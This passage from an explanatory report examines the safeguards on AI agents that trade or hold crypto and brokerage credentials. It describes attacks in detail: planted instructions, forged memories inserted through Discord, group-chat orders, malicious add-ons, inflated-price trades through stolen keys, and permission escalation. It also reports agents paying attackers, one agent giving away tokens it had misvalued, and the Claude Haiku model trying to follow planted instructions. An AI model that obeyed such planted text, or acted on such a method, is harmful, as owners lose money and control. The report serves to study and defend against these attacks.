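A list of approved recipients stops most thefts, because the thief's address is not on it. In Binance's wallet, the agent can send tokens only to addresses in the user's address book, and Binance's *Tutorial and Use Cases* says that the user must add them in the app beforehand. An attacker who has deceived the agent would then also have to deceive the owner into adding the address. He might do so by having the agent report that a supplier has changed its address, but this would take more time.

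A wallet can be restricted to a list of approved contracts, which are programs on a blockchain. Many exchange contracts let the caller name someone else to receive the proceeds of a swap, so an agent can use them to send money to others unless the wallet also checks the recipient.

Lists of permitted assets are meant to keep the agent away from assets whose price one person can control. Kraken lets users restrict a key to certain trading pairs and limit the size of positions. Binance's wallet has a setting that allows only verified tokens. Such a list makes it much harder to defraud the agent with a manipulated asset, but it does not prevent ordinary trading losses, since a verified token can still lose half its value.

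### Losing money without breaking a limit

An agent with no right to withdraw money can still lose most of it by trading, without breaking any limit and even if the market doesn't move. Suppose the agent has $1,000 and a mandate to trade actively, and each trade moves the whole balance and costs 1% of it through fees and the gap between buying and selling prices. The account holds $990 after one trade, $980.10 after two, and 1,000 × 0.99ⁿ dollars after *n* trades. After 100 trades it holds about $366. An agent that traded every five minutes would get there in less than nine hours.

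One per cent is far too high an estimate of the cost of trading shares in a large company, and may be too low for an obscure token. At 0.05% a trade, the same 100 trades would leave about $951. The example is therefore a warning about frequent trading in markets with high costs, where a crypto agent with a vague mandate may end up.

Permission scopes limit theft better than bad trading. A thief has to move money out of the account, and software can check for that without analyzing the market. A bad trade uses a permission the owner granted on purpose, and it looks much like a good trade when the agent places the order.

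Some hard limits do restrict trading itself. The 100 trades in the example add up to about $63,400 of orders, so a $1,000 daily cap on turnover would spread the same damage over nine weeks and give the owner time to notice. MetaMask's outflow limit works partly this way, because it counts swaps as well as payments. A loss limit is more direct. If the exchange withdrew the agent's trading rights once the balance fell below $800, the agent would stop after 23 trades with about $794 left. According to the OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports, Binance launched its agent platform without a loss limit and left risk control to the limits users set on the sub-account. Writing "Stop if you lose 20%" in the prompt is no substitute for a limit the exchange enforces, because the agent may work from an old balance or decide that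 the price is about to recover.

An attacker can also use bad prices to steal. Suppose a token usually trades at $1 and hardly anyone is selling it. An attacker buys 100 tokens for about $100 and offers them at $10 each. He then uses a stolen trade-only key, or a prompt injection, to make the victim's account buy $1,000 worth at whatever price is on offer. If nobody is selling for less, the exchange matches the two orders. The victim now owns 100 tokens worth about $100, and the attacker has $1,000 that he can withdraw from his own account, even though the exchange enforced the ban on withdrawals from the victim's account throughout.

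Selling to the victim at an inflated price works badly in a busy market, because the exchange would fill the victim's order from cheaper sellers first. Restricting the agent to heavily traded assets is therefore a good defence, and so is rejecting any order priced more than, say, 2% away from the last trade. The exchange may also spot the pattern and freeze the attacker's account before the attacker withdraws the money.

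On a public blockchain, an attacker can exploit the agent's trades without controlling the agent. Anyone can see many pending transactions before the network adds them to a block, and the survey *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) explains several ways traders profit from this. In a "sandwich" attack, a trader sees the agent's pending purchase, buys first to push up the price, lets the agent buy at the higher price and then sells immediately. Swap programs usually accept a worst acceptable price and cancel the swap if the market price is worse. But the agent normally chooses this price, so the protection is only as reliable as the agent unless the wallet enforces its own limit.

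### Smart-contract wallets and session keys

Algithami compares the private key of an ordinary crypto wallet to a bearer asset, like cash. A smart-contract wallet is instead a program on the blockchain whose code determines which transactions it accepts and from whom. The ERC-4337 standard supports such wallets on Ethereum.

The owner can keep the main key and give the agent a session key, a temporary second key with narrower rights. The wallet might accept this key's signature only for swaps between USDC and ether, on one exchange, for up to $200 a day, until Friday. When the agent signs a transaction, the computers that maintain the blockchain run the wallet's program, which rejects anything outside those terms. This works without relying on any company to be online or honest. A thief who copies the session key is bound by the same limits and can use it only until it expires.

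The program that enforces a spending cap can contain mistakes, which can be expensive on a blockchain. It also needs an outside price feed to enforce a cap set in dollars. A cap set in tokens doesn't need a price feed, but it becomes looser or tighter as the token's price moves.

Token approvals are a less obvious gap. A swap often requires the wallet to approve another program to take tokens from it, up to a stated amount. If the agent grants an unlimited approval and the program turns out to be malicious, it can still take the approved tokens after the session key expires. Circle counts each approval at its full amount against the spending limit and advises owners to approve only as much as each program needs.

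### Policy engines

A policy engine makes similar checks in a company's software before anything reaches the blockchain. The agent proposes a transaction, the engine compares it with the owner's rules, and the company signs it, rejects it or asks the owner. The agent never holds the private key. Binance's wallet works this way. It splits the key so that no single device or server ever holds all of it, and it checks every request from the agent against the daily limit, the token list and the rule on high-risk transactions. According to Circle's *Agent Wallets*, Circle also screens transfers against sanctions lists.

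MetaMask simulates a transaction first to estimate how much value would leave the wallet, rather than only comparing the stated amount with a cap. This can catch a harmful transaction that has a harmless description. The simulation can still be wrong, because the market or another program may change in the seconds before the real transaction goes through.

The choice between a policy engine and a smart-contract wallet is partly a choice of whom to trust. A company can update its engine within hours when a new scam appears, whereas a program on a blockchain may be difficult to change. But an owner who relies on the engine depends on the company's servers, staff and judgment of what is risky. A limit may also cover less than its name suggests. MetaMask's outflow limit applies only in one mode and with one type of wallet. Circle's global spending limit does not restrict which contracts the agent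 calls, so Circle tells owners to add a list of allowed contracts.

### Signed mandates and automatic payments

The mechanisms so far protect an account, whereas Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to protect a purchase by attaching proof of what the user wanted. The user signs a machine-readable statement, for instance that the agent may spend up to $120 on running shoes before Friday. AP2 calls this statement a mandate, a narrower meaning of the word than everything a user has told an agent. The shop or the payment company can compare the purchase with the terms and check the signature, which no longer matches if someone has altered the terms.

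Signed terms become a hard limit if a payment company refuses any transaction outside them. If no one in the payment chain checks them, they are only evidence for a later dispute. The signature shows that the user agreed to "running shoes under $120", but not that the agent chose a decent pair or that the user noticed how much the wording allowed. Mao and colleagues describe AP2, as of early 2026, as a research proposal without a widely adopted reference implementation, so few retail users can have relied on it by then. AP2 is also a payment protocol, so it would not stop an agent from buying the wrong shares in a brokerage account.

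The x402 protocol, which the exchange Coinbase started, lets an agent pay for web pages and data feeds without anyone's approval. When the agent requests one that costs money, the server returns the web status code 402, "Payment Required", with instructions for paying. The agent pays and repeats the request. Mao and colleagues found early use of x402 at Coinbase and a growing set of tools for it.

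The x402 message exchange doesn't set a budget for the agent, so the wallet has to. Circle applies its spending limits to x402 payments, and according to tbreak, Binance's wallet limits them to $20 a day, enough for 2,000 requests at one cent each. A malicious server that tricked agents into paying for rubbish could take $20 a day from each victim. That loss is tolerable for the victim, but might be quite profitable for the server if it had many victims.

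### Approval of every order

With approval prompts, a person rather than the policy engine decides whether an order goes through. The prompts are a hard limit only if software outside the model holds the order until the person answers, and not all firms that advertise approvals do this.

Kraken's rule is the strictest as written, requiring the user's consent for every order, transfer and withdrawal. The MCP server requests this consent through a prompt that the AI application displays. If the application cannot display the prompt, an order goes through when the model itself marks it as acknowledged. The rule is therefore a hard limit only in applications that can display the prompt, and little more than a prompt instruction in the rest. Kraken advises users of those other applications to rely on the application's own approval prompts. Users can also turn the approvals off with a setting when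 they start the server.

Binance's guide says that the agent restates each order and waits for the user's "yes". The guide does not mention any check at the exchange that would stop an agent from skipping this step. tbreak reports that users can choose between approving every order and letting the agent run autonomously.

Robinhood's default approvals apply to agents inside the app. An outside agent can place an order without simulating it first, since Robinhood lists simulating and placing orders as separate tools. In its May announcement, Robinhood (2026) said that agents would preview orders "when appropriate", which does not commit them to previewing every order. Robinhood also warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer tells it to act without asking.

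Under the agreement for Robinhood's employee testers, automations could run as often as once a minute, and pausing one or turning approvals back on would not cancel an order that Robinhood had already received. Binance has an emergency stop that disconnects all agents and cancels their open orders and positions in one step. Kraken offers a "dead man's switch", which cancels open orders if the trading program stops sending regular signals. This helps when an agent crashes, but not when it makes bad trades, because an agent that is still running will keep sending the signals.

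### The settings side by side

| Product | Money within reach | Approval of trades | Caps | Sending money out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binance, exchange trading | Sub-account that the user funds by hand | Agent asks first; autonomy also possible, according to tbreak | No separate trading cap, according to tbreak | Unavailable to agents |
| Binance Agentic Wallet | The wallet's balance | Agent asks first; the app can reject high-risk transactions or ask again | Daily limit, which the user can change in the app | Address-book recipients only |
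| Robinhood | Dedicated account | On by default in the app; with outside agents, depends on the user's instructions and on whether approvals have reached the account | Account balance, unless the account has margin | No withdrawal function in the published list of tools |
| Bybit AI Sub-Account | Separate account by default | Owner can monitor the agent without intervening | User sets caps on holdings, transfers and leverage | Off |
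| Kraken | The account that the key opens | Every order, with the gap described above | User can set position sizes and trading pairs on the key | Only with the "funding" service and a key that allows it |

Bybit's separate account and Robinhood's in-app approvals are defaults, so they protect even a customer who has never thought about permissions. Bybit also lists many caps, but its announcement gives no amounts, so it is unclear how much a customer who accepts the defaults could lose. Kraken's position limits are useful, but they are on a settings page that a beginner may never open. A careful user could probably make any of these products fairly safe against theft, but none of the firms describes an automatic stop when trading losses reach a set amount.

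### A signature each time, or freedom within bounds

Ledger makes hardware devices that store private keys and sign crypto transactions, and it wants a person to sign what an agent proposes. Ledger's *Best Practices When Using AI Agents in Crypto* sums this up as "Agents propose. Humans approve." MoonPay, a crypto payments company, made the first product built on Ledger's approval software. Its agent suggests trades, and the user confirms each one on the device.

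The best argument for requiring the owner's signature on a separate device is that rules can test only for what someone thought of in advance, while a person may notice that a transfer makes no sense. Blockchains "execute exactly what they receive", according to Charles Guillemet, Ledger's chief technology officer, so the last chance to catch a mistake comes before the signature. The private key never leaves the device, which also has its own screen. If malicious software on the computer alters what the agent proposes, the owner sees the altered version before signing. Ledger mentions a case from April 2026 in which a malicious "router", a service that passes messages between users and language models, drained about $500,000 from a wallet by inserting instructions. A signature on a separate device could have prevented that, provided the owner read the screen. Ledger sells such devices, but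 its commercial interest doesn't weaken the argument.

MetaMask's agent wallet follows the other approach, bounded autonomy. *Agent Wallet* describes an agent that operates "inside user-defined limits". *Trading modes* describes Guard Mode, which lets transactions through if they are within the owner's lists and outflow limit. The owner has to approve exceptions, such as a payment outside the lists or a higher limit, and anything that looks malicious or risky.

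The main argument for bounded autonomy is that it demands less of the owner's attention. If an agent checked the market every five minutes in a US trading session and proposed an order each time, approving all 78 orders at half a minute each would take 39 minutes a day. It could take longer in crypto markets, which never close. The price may also move before the owner answers. A software limit applies to the last order in the same way as the first, and an owner who sees only the exceptions has more reason to read them, though user studies are needed to show whether people do.

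Limits help only while the owner keeps them, and MetaMask makes them easy to remove. Its Beast Mode has no allowlists and asks for approval only when a transaction looks malicious or risky. An agent can also run the set-up on the user's behalf. The documentation tells agents to ask the user which mode to choose, so the user's control over the hard limits depends on the agent following a prompt instruction. MetaMask does at least default to Guard Mode if neither mode is specified in an unattended set-up.

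The two camps' positions are closer than their slogans. Ledger also recommends a threshold above which the agent must ask, accepts that agents can execute small, low-risk transactions, and plans devices that will enforce daily limits and lists of addresses. The camps still disagree about where the threshold should be, and it probably should not be the same for transfers as for trades. Most retail customers seldom pay a new recipient and cannot reverse a crypto payment, so requiring a signature for each new recipient takes little time and prevents a great deal of loss. Approving every trade takes far more time and prevents less. In the $1,000 example, the owner would have seen 100 requests for trades that each cost $10 or less, and might well have approved them all.

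### The limits against the two main cases

Lobstar Wilde gave away 52 million tokens because it had the wrong figure for how many it had just bought. A prompt instruction never to give away more than $500 would not have stopped this, because the agent mistakenly valued the gift at about $300.

A hard cap of $500 on each transfer would have stopped the payment, as long as the software priced the tokens correctly. Circle describes its spending limits in USDC, so they may not cover a memecoin that strangers have sent to the wallet. A sub-account would not have helped, because Pash had not deposited most of the money at risk. A list of approved recipients would have prevented the loss, but it would also have blocked every gift Pash had been happy to allow.

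It is harder to judge whether an approval requirement would have stopped the loss. The request would have reached Pash in the middle of a routine he enjoyed, and he had little reason to be suspicious. He would surely have refused if the screen had shown a value of $250,000, but he might have approved the request if it had shown only the number of tokens, since even small gifts of a cheap memecoin run to many thousands of tokens.

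The Grok-linked wallet failed before the payment order, when the attacker expanded its powers by sending it a membership token. Ledger describes this as a jump from read-only access to full execution. Binance's rule that only the user can change the settings, in the app, would have blocked that step. The wallet should then have been unable to act on the payment order that Grok translated (from Morse code, according to Ledger).

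Ledger uses this theft to argue for human approval, but nobody was in charge of the wallet to give it. If Bankr had asked for confirmation in a reply on X, the attacker could have tried to get Grok to post that too. A wallet with no human in charge is protected only by its default settings. An approval rule would have worked if it blocked any transfer that nobody answered for. An empty list of permitted recipients would also have worked, because the wallet could still have received trading fees but could not have sent money to anyone.

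How much a default cap would have reduced the loss depends on the size of the cap. The tokens were worth about $174,000. A cap of $50,000 a day, the figure tbreak gives for swaps in Binance's wallet, would have let the thief take more than a quarter of that on the first day and the rest by the fourth. At $500 a day, he would have needed 348 days. That would have given the DRB community, whose members say they identified him after the actual theft, plenty of time to warn others.

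## Security tests and scans of agents that hold credentials

Security researchers study these agents in two ways. Some attack an agent under controlled conditions and count how often it misdirects money or gives away credentials. Others scan the internet and add-on marketplaces to count the agents and packages that an attacker could use. Estimating a rate of loss from either kind of study would also require knowing how often criminals attempt these attacks.

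### Twelve routes from an attack to a loss

Mao and colleagues divided a financial agent into layers, such as the model's reasoning, its tools, the custody of its keys and the settlement of its payments. They examined each pair of layers for routes by which a compromise in one could bypass the other's defences and cause harm there, and identified twelve.

| Route | How it works | Works cited as direct evidence | Their assessment |
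|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to transaction | Planted text makes the agent sign a payment | 3 | Most immediate |
| Tool to reasoning | A tool returns false data, and the agent decides badly | 3 | Most immediate |
| Tool to transaction | A tool alters the payment after the agent has decided correctly | 3 | Most immediate |
| Supply chain to integrity | A tampered add-on or component changes transactions | 2 | Most immediate |
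| Prompt to key | Planted text gets past the protection around the private key | 1 | – |
| Oracle to position | A slightly wrong price feed distorts a portfolio over time | 2 | Slow, hard to detect |
| Negotiation to compliance | Payments stay just under the size that triggers a report | 1 | Slow, hard to detect |
| Collusion to escrow | Dishonest evaluators release money held for a deal | 2 | Slow; speculative in one passage |
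| Agent to market | A counterparty exploits the model's biases in negotiation | 2 | – |
| Identity to market | Fake identities build up trust and then manipulate prices | 1 | – |
| Model to authorisation | A backdoor in the model defeats the spending check | 1 | More speculative |
| Regulation to integrity | A legal gap makes laundering possible | 1 | More speculative |

Mao and colleagues define direct evidence as a confirmed incident, a proof of concept or an experiment, but they sometimes apply the label loosely. For collusion over escrow, the two works they cite are the documentation of a commerce protocol and a proposed standard, and neither is an attack. That may be why they call this route speculative in their methods section, although they later drop the qualification.

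Several of the routes matter mainly to agents that do business with each other. For example, a customer whose agent buys shares through a broker has no money in escrow. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 mostly cover the four routes rated most immediate, along with memory poisoning. Mao and colleagues discuss memory poisoning as a threat to the agent's integrity but do not list it as a separate route.

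### False memories

In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025), Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, most of them at Princeton, attacked ElizaOS, an open-source framework for crypto agents. They gave an agent an X account and an Ethereum wallet and told it to engage with replies. When a reply asked for a transfer, the agent sent 0.001 ether of real money. This is the simplest form of the prompt-to-transaction route, and the researchers stopped it by marking all replies as outside data and telling the model not to follow instructions in them.

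The researchers then bypassed the defence through the agent's memory. An attacker on Discord, a chat service, sent the agent a message containing a forged record of earlier conversation, followed by a harmless question. The agent answered the question and stored the whole message. ElizaOS shares one memory across users and platforms, so when someone later requested a transfer on X, the agent retrieved the forged record and sent test tokens to the attacker. The label on outside data did not help, because the model received the forged record as part of its own history.

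The researchers built a benchmark of 135 multi-step crypto tasks with 564 attacks and ran it on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Against Sonnet 3.7, the most advanced model, ordinary prompt injections almost never worked, but false memories succeeded 55.1% of the time. Telling the agent to be careful, or to ask before paying, helped much more against injections than against false memories. Retraining worked best. After the researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on examples of such attacks, the attacks' success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%. But they measured this only on 31 single-step tasks, and a retail customer cannot realistically retrain a model. The benchmark also places the false memory directly in the prompt, so it does not test whether an attacker could plant it.

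A year later, *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) found much the same weakness in newer models. The researchers ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini with access to Gmail and to Stripe, a payments company, and tested four models on 88 cases each. In 12 cases, they tried to get an agent they had not tampered with to take a harmful action, such as issuing an unauthorised refund. In the other 76, they had first planted something in the agent's memory, personality files or add-ons. An attack counted as a success only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation.

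| Tampering beforehand | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 25.0% | 26.7% | 36.7% |
| False memory | 44.2% | 80.8% | 89.2% | 83.3% |
| Altered personality files | 33.1% | 63.1% | 85.4% | 75.4% |
| Malicious add-on | 55.4% | 57.7% | 88.5% | 71.5% |

The agents accepted between 87.5% and 100% of the false memories that the researchers tried to plant. Wang and colleagues then tested defences on Sonnet 4.5, the most vulnerable model. A security add-on that made the agent go through a checklist before acting cut the success rate of attacks using false memories to 17.5%. Attacks using malicious add-ons still succeeded 63.8% of the time, because an add-on can contain code that runs without the model reading it. The checklist did very little unless it was loaded at the start of every session, and most non-programmers would stop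 after installing it.

Another defence was to tell the agent to wait for the owner's approval before changing its memory or personality files. This cut the average share of attacks that got into the files from 87.0% to 5.0%. But the share of legitimate updates that got through also fell, from 100% to 13.2% at best and 0.5% with Gemini. An owner could presumably approve the good updates by hand, but would have to tell them from the bad ones. The researchers delivered their prompts over Telegram, so the tests began with the agent already reading the attacker's words.

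### Orders planted in chats, emails and documents

An attack's chance of success depends greatly on the channel through which the attacker's text arrives. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) connected OpenClaw to test accounts for email and group chat and to a real Solana wallet with a small balance. They ran 169 attacks on each of five models. The attacker's five goals included transferring crypto, stealing wallet files and switching off the firewall. Success rates ranged from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-5.3-Codex, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 in between.

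All 15 attacks through group chats succeeded against every model. OpenClaw's default policy lets anyone in a group address the agent, and the software passes their messages to the model with the same label as the owner's. The model therefore has little basis for telling a stranger's order from the owner's. Bankr's rule for posts on X has a similar fault. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.6, 15 came through group chats. Attacks by email succeeded in 2% to 20% of cases, depending on the model, and attacks through documents on the agent's computer succeeded in 0% to 50%.

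The overall rates therefore depend heavily on the mix of channels, and would have been much higher with more group-chat cases. They also pool all five goals, so they do not measure theft alone. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not repeat the runs to see how much the results vary.

Their defence combined a filter on incoming text with a check on every tool call, and no attack got through when they tested it with GPT-5.3-Codex. It interrupted only 9 of 899 tool calls in ordinary work. But they had written seven of its rules for the resources targeted in the benchmark, and they warn against treating the result as evidence of general protection. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) also notes that a defence can score well on existing benchmarks by refusing broadly, which produces a "false sense of security" about harder tasks in which the agent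 has to act on what it reads.

Recent models are better at ignoring planted instructions. Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, had Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku each carry out ten tasks with a wallet, six of which contained a planted instruction. Opus resisted five of the six. Haiku, by its own report, tried to follow two that Opus had declined, and a safety filter in the surrounding software blocked the attempts. Both models proposed a deposit into a fake bridge, a service that claims to move crypto between blockchains, because the documentation they were reading recommended it. The request looked exactly like a legitimate one, so an owner asked to approve it would probably have seen nothing wrong. Twenty runs are too few to estimate a rate, and the models knew they were on a test network, which may have made them more careful.

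Even a low attack success rate is poor protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 65% of the time. *FinVault* (2026), a benchmark that tests ten models in jobs such as lending, insurance and payments, therefore also reports the share of weaknesses that at least one of eight attack techniques can exploit.

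### False facts and changed conditions

An attacker may do better by giving a trading agent false information than by planting commands. In *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), false information succeeded against a trading agent in 62% of tests, while planted commands succeeded in only 14%. Invented facts succeeded most often, at 79.1%. A quarter of the commands were aimed at tools, which this agent did not have, but excluding them would raise the success rate for commands to about 19% at most. The success of falsified trading signals also depended on the agent's current position. They worked 91% of the time when it was holding and 12% when it was already buying.

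The agent was probably easier to fool because it had no tools and could not look for a second report. Even so, the tool-to-reasoning route deserves more attention from brokerage customers than it gets. A false story could make the agent buy a thinly traded share from the person who spread it, and a ban on withdrawals would not prevent that. A model that scores well on tests of planted commands may still believe the story.

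Ghosh also studied transactions that turn harmful after the agent has chosen them, a close relative of the tool-to-transaction route. An attacker can use the seconds between a wallet's check and the real transaction to change the conditions, for example by raising the fee that a token charges on transfers. Ghosh compared several safeguards on 260 scripted scenarios, of which 140 were harmful:

- A fixed list of approved addresses and contracts prevented 71.4% of the harm, but refused 20 of the 120 harmless transactions.
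- Simulating the transaction beforehand and checking the result against a policy prevented 57.9%. It missed all 50 scenarios in which conditions changed after the check.
- Claude Opus 5.5, reviewing each transaction in a smaller set of scenarios, prevented 58.3%. Showing it a clean simulation backfired with one type of trap, which it then approved in five cases out of five instead of two.
- Ghosh's own system prevented 93.6%. It attaches conditions that the wallet checks during execution, such as a minimum amount it must receive, and the whole transaction is void if one of them fails.

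Each of the system's nine failures was a series of small bad trades. Each trade lost about 1.8%, within the permitted loss per transaction of 3% of the value sent out plus $25. Only the loss budget of $5,000 per session limited the damage, which reached $4,760 at most. These settings suit the test wallet, which held about $1.85 million, but the same formula would permit a $28 loss on a $100 swap, and a $5,000 budget would never protect an account holding $1,250. Ghosh designed both the attacks and the defence, and says the percentages do not predict results against real attackers.

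### Add-ons without a reliable review

OpenClaw users share add-ons on a marketplace called ClawHub. Anyone with an account on GitHub, a site for sharing code, can upload one, and an agent can install add-ons by itself (*VeriGrey*, 2026). A malicious add-on is the most direct example of the supply-chain route.

Counts of malicious add-ons differ widely. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit by the security company Koi, which found 341 malicious add-ons among 2,857, or 12%, and later raised the number to 824. Some of them installed programs that steal stored credentials, which would include an exchange key. The paper's own snapshot, from 31 May 2026, has 206 malicious verdicts among 67,453 add-ons, or 0.3%. By then the marketplace was more than twenty times as large as the set Koi audited, and it may have removed many of the packages Koi found. The methods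 also differed, since the later verdicts came from an automated review, nearly always by GPT-5.5.

The same review called another 25,504 add-ons suspicious, or 38% of the total. These are not necessarily malicious. NVIDIA's scanner SkillSpector, which flagged most of them, looks for add-ons that could do a lot of harm, and an honest trading add-on that needs an exchange key and internet access could easily fit that description. SkillSpector flagged only 14 of the 206 malicious add-ons, while VirusTotal, a service that pools the results of many antivirus programs, flagged 150. Only 0.69% of all add-ons drew a warning from all three scanners on the marketplace, and 81.9% of those with any warning had it from just one.

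These results give a beginner very little guidance. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) reports that SkillSpector's scoring marks up to 45.8% of the add-ons analysed as not recommended for installation. People who see warnings on nearly half of packages will probably learn to ignore them. Koc and his co-authors work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they have an interest in the marketplace and in one of the scanners, but their findings do not show either in a favourable light.

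Ratings and download numbers cannot replace a scan. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) notes that they do not reliably identify malicious code. It also describes an attack through Axios, a software component that many programs use. In early 2026 someone took over the publishing credentials for Axios and released a malicious version that reached OpenClaw installations. The owners of those installations had never chosen Axios, and most would not have known that they were running it.

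Credentials seem easy to take once an attacker has some influence over the agent. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports that in tests of QClaw, an OpenClaw variant, 85.7% of attempts to access credentials succeeded, compared with 13.3% of attempts to tamper with data or cause similar damage.

### Counting agents open to the internet

An attacker can bypass the language model if the agent's control page is reachable from the internet. Published counts of exposed OpenClaw agents range from 1,800 to 500,000, mainly because they measure different things at different times.

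Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 control pages found on 31 January 2026. Censys searched for the titles "Moltbot Control" and "clawdbot Control", which use two earlier names of the software. It did not search for the name OpenClaw, which had come into use the day before. Most of the pages required an access token, so a stranger could see them but not use them.

Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, counted more than 30,000 distinct OpenClaw installations for the security company Bitsight. He scanned the whole internet daily from 27 January to 8 February on OpenClaw's default network port. His total covers every installation he saw in that period, so it includes agents that were online for only a day, but it excludes any whose owners had changed the port.

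SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports more than 40,000 exposed installations in the first 24 hours of scanning. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* counts 40,214 installations at 28,663 internet addresses, so counting installations gives a total 40% higher than counting addresses. Estimates of the share at risk differ more, from 35.4% on SecurityScorecard's page to 63% in Infosecurity Magazine. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports 12,812 installations on which an attacker could run any program, which is 32% of the installations or 45% of the addresses. SecurityScorecard updated its online count every 15 minutes, and the reports probably differ because journalists copied it at different times.

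Hunt.io's *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* counted only installations with one flaw, which lets a visitor read stored API tokens without logging in, and found over 17,500. The lowest figure, about 1,800 agents leaking keys and other data, comes from OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks*, which is an AI-generated summary.

The highest figure, about 500,000 agents facing the internet, is the hardest to check. *ASTELD* (2026), a proposal for classifying agents, attributes it to "live checks" in late March, along with counts of 30,000 agents that carried material risks and 15,000 that attackers could exploit directly. The two smaller numbers look like the February results from Bitsight and SecurityScorecard under a later date, and Cruz had counted exposed agents without testing each for weaknesses. Bitsight's later numbers are much lower than 500,000.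 Its *Openclaw Products Global Footprint*, a page that changes with its scans, listed about 74,700 observations at one time and about 54,500 at another. Around 94% were in the technology sector, which includes companies that rent out servers.

All four scanning firms have a commercial reason to publicise large numbers. Bitsight sells cyber-risk management, SecurityScorecard sells custom intelligence feeds, and Censys and Hunt.io sell access to their search tools. Censys did mention the tokens, however, which make its own number less alarming. MITRE (2026), a non-profit research organisation, also investigated exposed OpenClaw control pages, so the evidence does not come only from vendors. At least one criminal has tried to sell this kind of access. According to Claw Times, an offer to sell entry to a chief executive's computer listed the API keys that his agent held for the broker Trading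 212.

A scan can identify an agent's software, but it normally cannot show whether the agent has a wallet or a brokerage key, or whether its owner can program. The number of non-programmers with money at risk through these agents is therefore unknown.

### From the researchers' machines to a beginner's

OpenClaw accepts connections only from the user's own computer unless the user changes the setting. Cruz describes how people undo this protection. Someone who wants to reach the agent from a phone rents a server, opens the connection and gets an error message. The message recommends a secure method that most beginners have never heard of, but also names a setting that permits insecure access. The software then requires a password, but accepts the single letter "a". OpenClaw's creator has warned that "most non-techies should not install this".

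Missed updates add to the problem. In Hunt.io's scan, 91% of the vulnerable installations still had one of the software's two abandoned names. Cruz saw the number of Moltbot installations keep rising after the software was renamed OpenClaw, and those older versions could run with no password. A study of users' reports, *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), collected 543 suggestions for protecting OpenClaw from Reddit posts and GitHub issues. It concludes that a secure installation needs several layers of defence. That is a lot to expect of someone who installed the software because it required no programming.

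The attack results probably also apply to beginners who install OpenClaw themselves, and may understate their risk. Zhao and colleagues used a recent version on a server with a firewall and automatic security updates, and the group-chat attacks that succeeded against every model relied on a default setting. A beginner may, however, give the agent fewer powers than the researchers did. The defence results apply to beginners much less well, because someone has to write the rules, retrain the model or make the checklist load in every session, and researchers did this in each study.

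None of these tests attacked an agent inside a broker's app, where the broker installs the updates and the customer has no control page to expose by accident. False news could still affect such an agent, and so could false memories if outsiders' text can reach its memory. Haiku tried to follow instructions that Opus declined, so a customer who picks the cheapest model may get one that is easier to deceive, but the evidence is weak because each task was run only once.

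## Trading trials: what agents earn and lose

An agent that follows its mandate and is never attacked can still lose its owner's money by trading badly. In most published trials, the typical agent lost money or earned less than an index fund would have, and no trial has shown convincingly that a model can pick investments well. The trials vary in realism. A back-test uses old prices to calculate what the agent's trades would have earned. Paper trading uses live prices and imaginary money. In a trial with real money, the agent pays real fees and can buy only what someone is willing to sell.

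### Alpha Arena

The best-known contest with real money is Alpha Arena, which the start-up Nof1 launched in October 2025. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, six models each received the same instructions and $10,000 to trade six cryptocurrencies on the exchange Hyperliquid. They traded perpetual futures, contracts with no expiry date that let a trader bet on a rise or a fall with borrowed money. Every two to three minutes, the software sent each model the latest prices, some technical indicators and the state of its account, but no news. The model replied with an order or left its positions alone.

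The contest ran for 17 days with leverage of up to 20 times, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). Qwen3-Max gained 22.3% and DeepSeek v3.1 gained 4.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 30.8%, Grok 4 lost 45.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 56.7% and GPT-5 lost 62.7%. Together, the six accounts shrank from $60,000 to about $43,200.

The results depended heavily on the closing date. *Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) notes that Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money around 27 October, a week before the end. Ross simulated a trader who bought and sold the same coins at random, with similar leverage and frequency. It matched the best model's profit at that point about 10% of the time. With six independent random traders, the chance of at least one doing so would be 47%. The models were not independent, since they all traded the same few coins, but a contest with six entrants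 still has a fair chance of producing an impressive winner by luck.

Nof1 held a second round from 20 November 2025, with eight models and tokens that track US technology shares. Each model entered four competitions with $10,000 in each, for a total stake of $320,000. One competition imposed strict stop-losses (orders that sell once a loss reaches a set size), one showed the models their rivals' results, one allowed maximum leverage, and one added no conditions. After two weeks the models had lost about a third of the money, and only 6 of the 32 accounts had made a profit, according to a Bloomberg story carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026).

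Grok 4.20 had the best result, gaining 34.6% in the competition where it could see its rivals' results. It made 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt, or about a hundred a day. Qwen had won the first round with only 43 trades in 17 days, so an owner who chose it in November because it traded rarely would have seen it trade far more often in the later round. The two rounds involved different assets and instructions, so it is hard to say what caused the change.

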